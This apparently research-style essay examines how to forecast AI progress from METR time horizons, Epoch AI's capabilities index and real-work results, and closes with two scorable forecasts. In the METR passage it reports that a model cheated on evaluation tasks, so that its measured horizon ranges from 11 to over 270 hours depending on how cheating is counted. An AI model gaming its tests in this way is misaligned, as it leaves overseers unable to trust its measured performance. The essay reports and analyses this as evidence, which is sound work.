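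Extrapolating the trend assumes that horizons will keep doubling at the same rate even though the methods that produce better models keep changing. It also treats every doubling as an equal step, which Fithian (2026) disputes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In his reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

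The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if harder tasks went to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

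The newest models are even harder to measure. METR warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A forecast that doesn't specify how to treat cheating could therefore be right or far off, depending on which figure is used.

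### Combined benchmark scores

Single benchmarks are poor material for long trends, because models soon reach the top of them. Epoch AI, a research group, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and fits them so that

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both. In late 2026 the two models with the highest index scores were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

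The index combines all of a model's results into one number, which works only if models that do better on some benchmarks tend to do better on the rest. Forecasting with it assumes that the same will hold for future models and benchmarks. The index has no natural unit, so some forecasters convert it into time horizons, which adds the assumption that the past relation between the two will hold. One such conversion put the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026.

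### Whether benchmark gains carry over to work

Most people who follow these trends care about what models can do at work. The trends are informative about this only if progress on benchmarks carries over to real jobs. METR itself points out that its tasks are "cleaner" than those jobs, which depend on background knowledge, other people and goals that no program can score.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. There is a similar gap in programming between test results and acceptable work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.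 The usual reasons were poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions.

According to OpenAI's figures on its own research, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. In 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it declared the goal met. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system could meet it while completing only 46% of much shorter tasks.

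In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the gap. At 80% reliability, he puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Horizons converted from the same models' index scores are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. The converted figures look reasonable, since a 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability would correspond to about 7 hours at 80% if the curve had the same shape as GPT-5's.

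The size of the gap depends heavily on the reliability level. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon not far below that range, perhaps a tenth or a twentieth of a work week. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and very few tasks might be short enough for that.

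If real-work horizons were always a fortieth of benchmark horizons, forecasters could correct for the gap by dividing by 40 and keep the same doubling time. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. Four months at one company is a short record, and employees may have started giving agents harder work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different horizons. It measured those trends on benchmarks too, so the OpenAI data are more relevant to real work, and they suggest that forecasters can't assume the benchmark doubling time applies there.

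METR's new tasks that call for judgment included designing evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and the staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are not yet enough tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

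### Predicting when a trend will break

A trend contains no information about when it will stop. Defenders of the structural position think that knowing what models have learned could provide that information. For example, the small addition models' scores on short numbers did not indicate that accuracy would collapse on longer ones, but someone who knew that the models' methods depended on length could have expected problems with longer numbers.

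No published forecast for leading models seems to have predicted a break in one of these trends from evidence about what a model had learned, stated a probability and later been scored. The closest examples concern how developers divide their computing power. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the horizon's growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of that computing power. A developer that raises this share from 1% to 50% can do 50 times as much reinforcement learning with the same total computing power, but after that it can at most double the amount without increasing the total. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

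Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly good reasons to expect that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours that month. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculates that the doubling time had fallen to about 135 days, from 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but without the large jump he had described. He had not given that jump a probability, so his argument can't be given a Brier score.

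Cotra suggests that agents' horizon could suddenly grow much faster if they learn to do 80-hour tasks consistently and to divide up larger projects. Her reason concerns the tasks more than the models, since a team can usually split a year-long project into parts that take a few weeks each. She doubts this strategy will fully work for agents, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole.

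Knowing how systems are trained also suggests where progress will be uneven. Reinforcement learning should help most on tasks where a program can check the answer, which fits the weak results on judgment tasks. Explaining results that are already known is weak evidence, but the same reasoning can be used to forecast how future systems will perform.

### Two forecasts that can be scored

The first forecast below extends METR's trend. The second starts from the hypothesis that training on automatic tests teaches a model what makes code pass, but much less about what makes it acceptable to its maintainers. The thresholds and probabilities are illustrative.

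| Part | From the trend | From the structural hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| System | The public model with the longest 50% horizon that METR has reported by 20 November 2027, with METR's tools | The same model, with the same tools and no advice from maintainers |
| Reference cases | GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours | Earlier AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, half of which maintainers rejected |
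| Shift | A year of further development | A year of further development, and new problems from projects outside SWE-bench |
| Measure | METR's central estimate on software tasks, counting cheating as failure | Share of 300 changes that pass all automatic tests but that maintainers, not told who wrote them, would refuse to merge |
| Threshold | At least 200 hours | At least 35% |
| Probability | 60% | 60% |
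| Scoring rule | Brier score; canceled if METR reports no new estimate | Brier score; canceled if maintainers judge fewer than 300 changes |

The horizon would reach about 400 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 130 hours if it doubled every 7 months, the older estimate. The 200-hour threshold therefore separates the two rates, and the 60% probability allows for a slowdown.

The structural hypothesis implies that rejections will stay common even if the horizon keeps growing. A forecaster who expects benchmark gains to carry over fully to work might give the second forecast a probability of only 20%. If maintainers reject 40% of the changes, that forecaster's penalty is 0.64, compared with 0.16 for someone who said 60%. If maintainers reject 20%, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.36.
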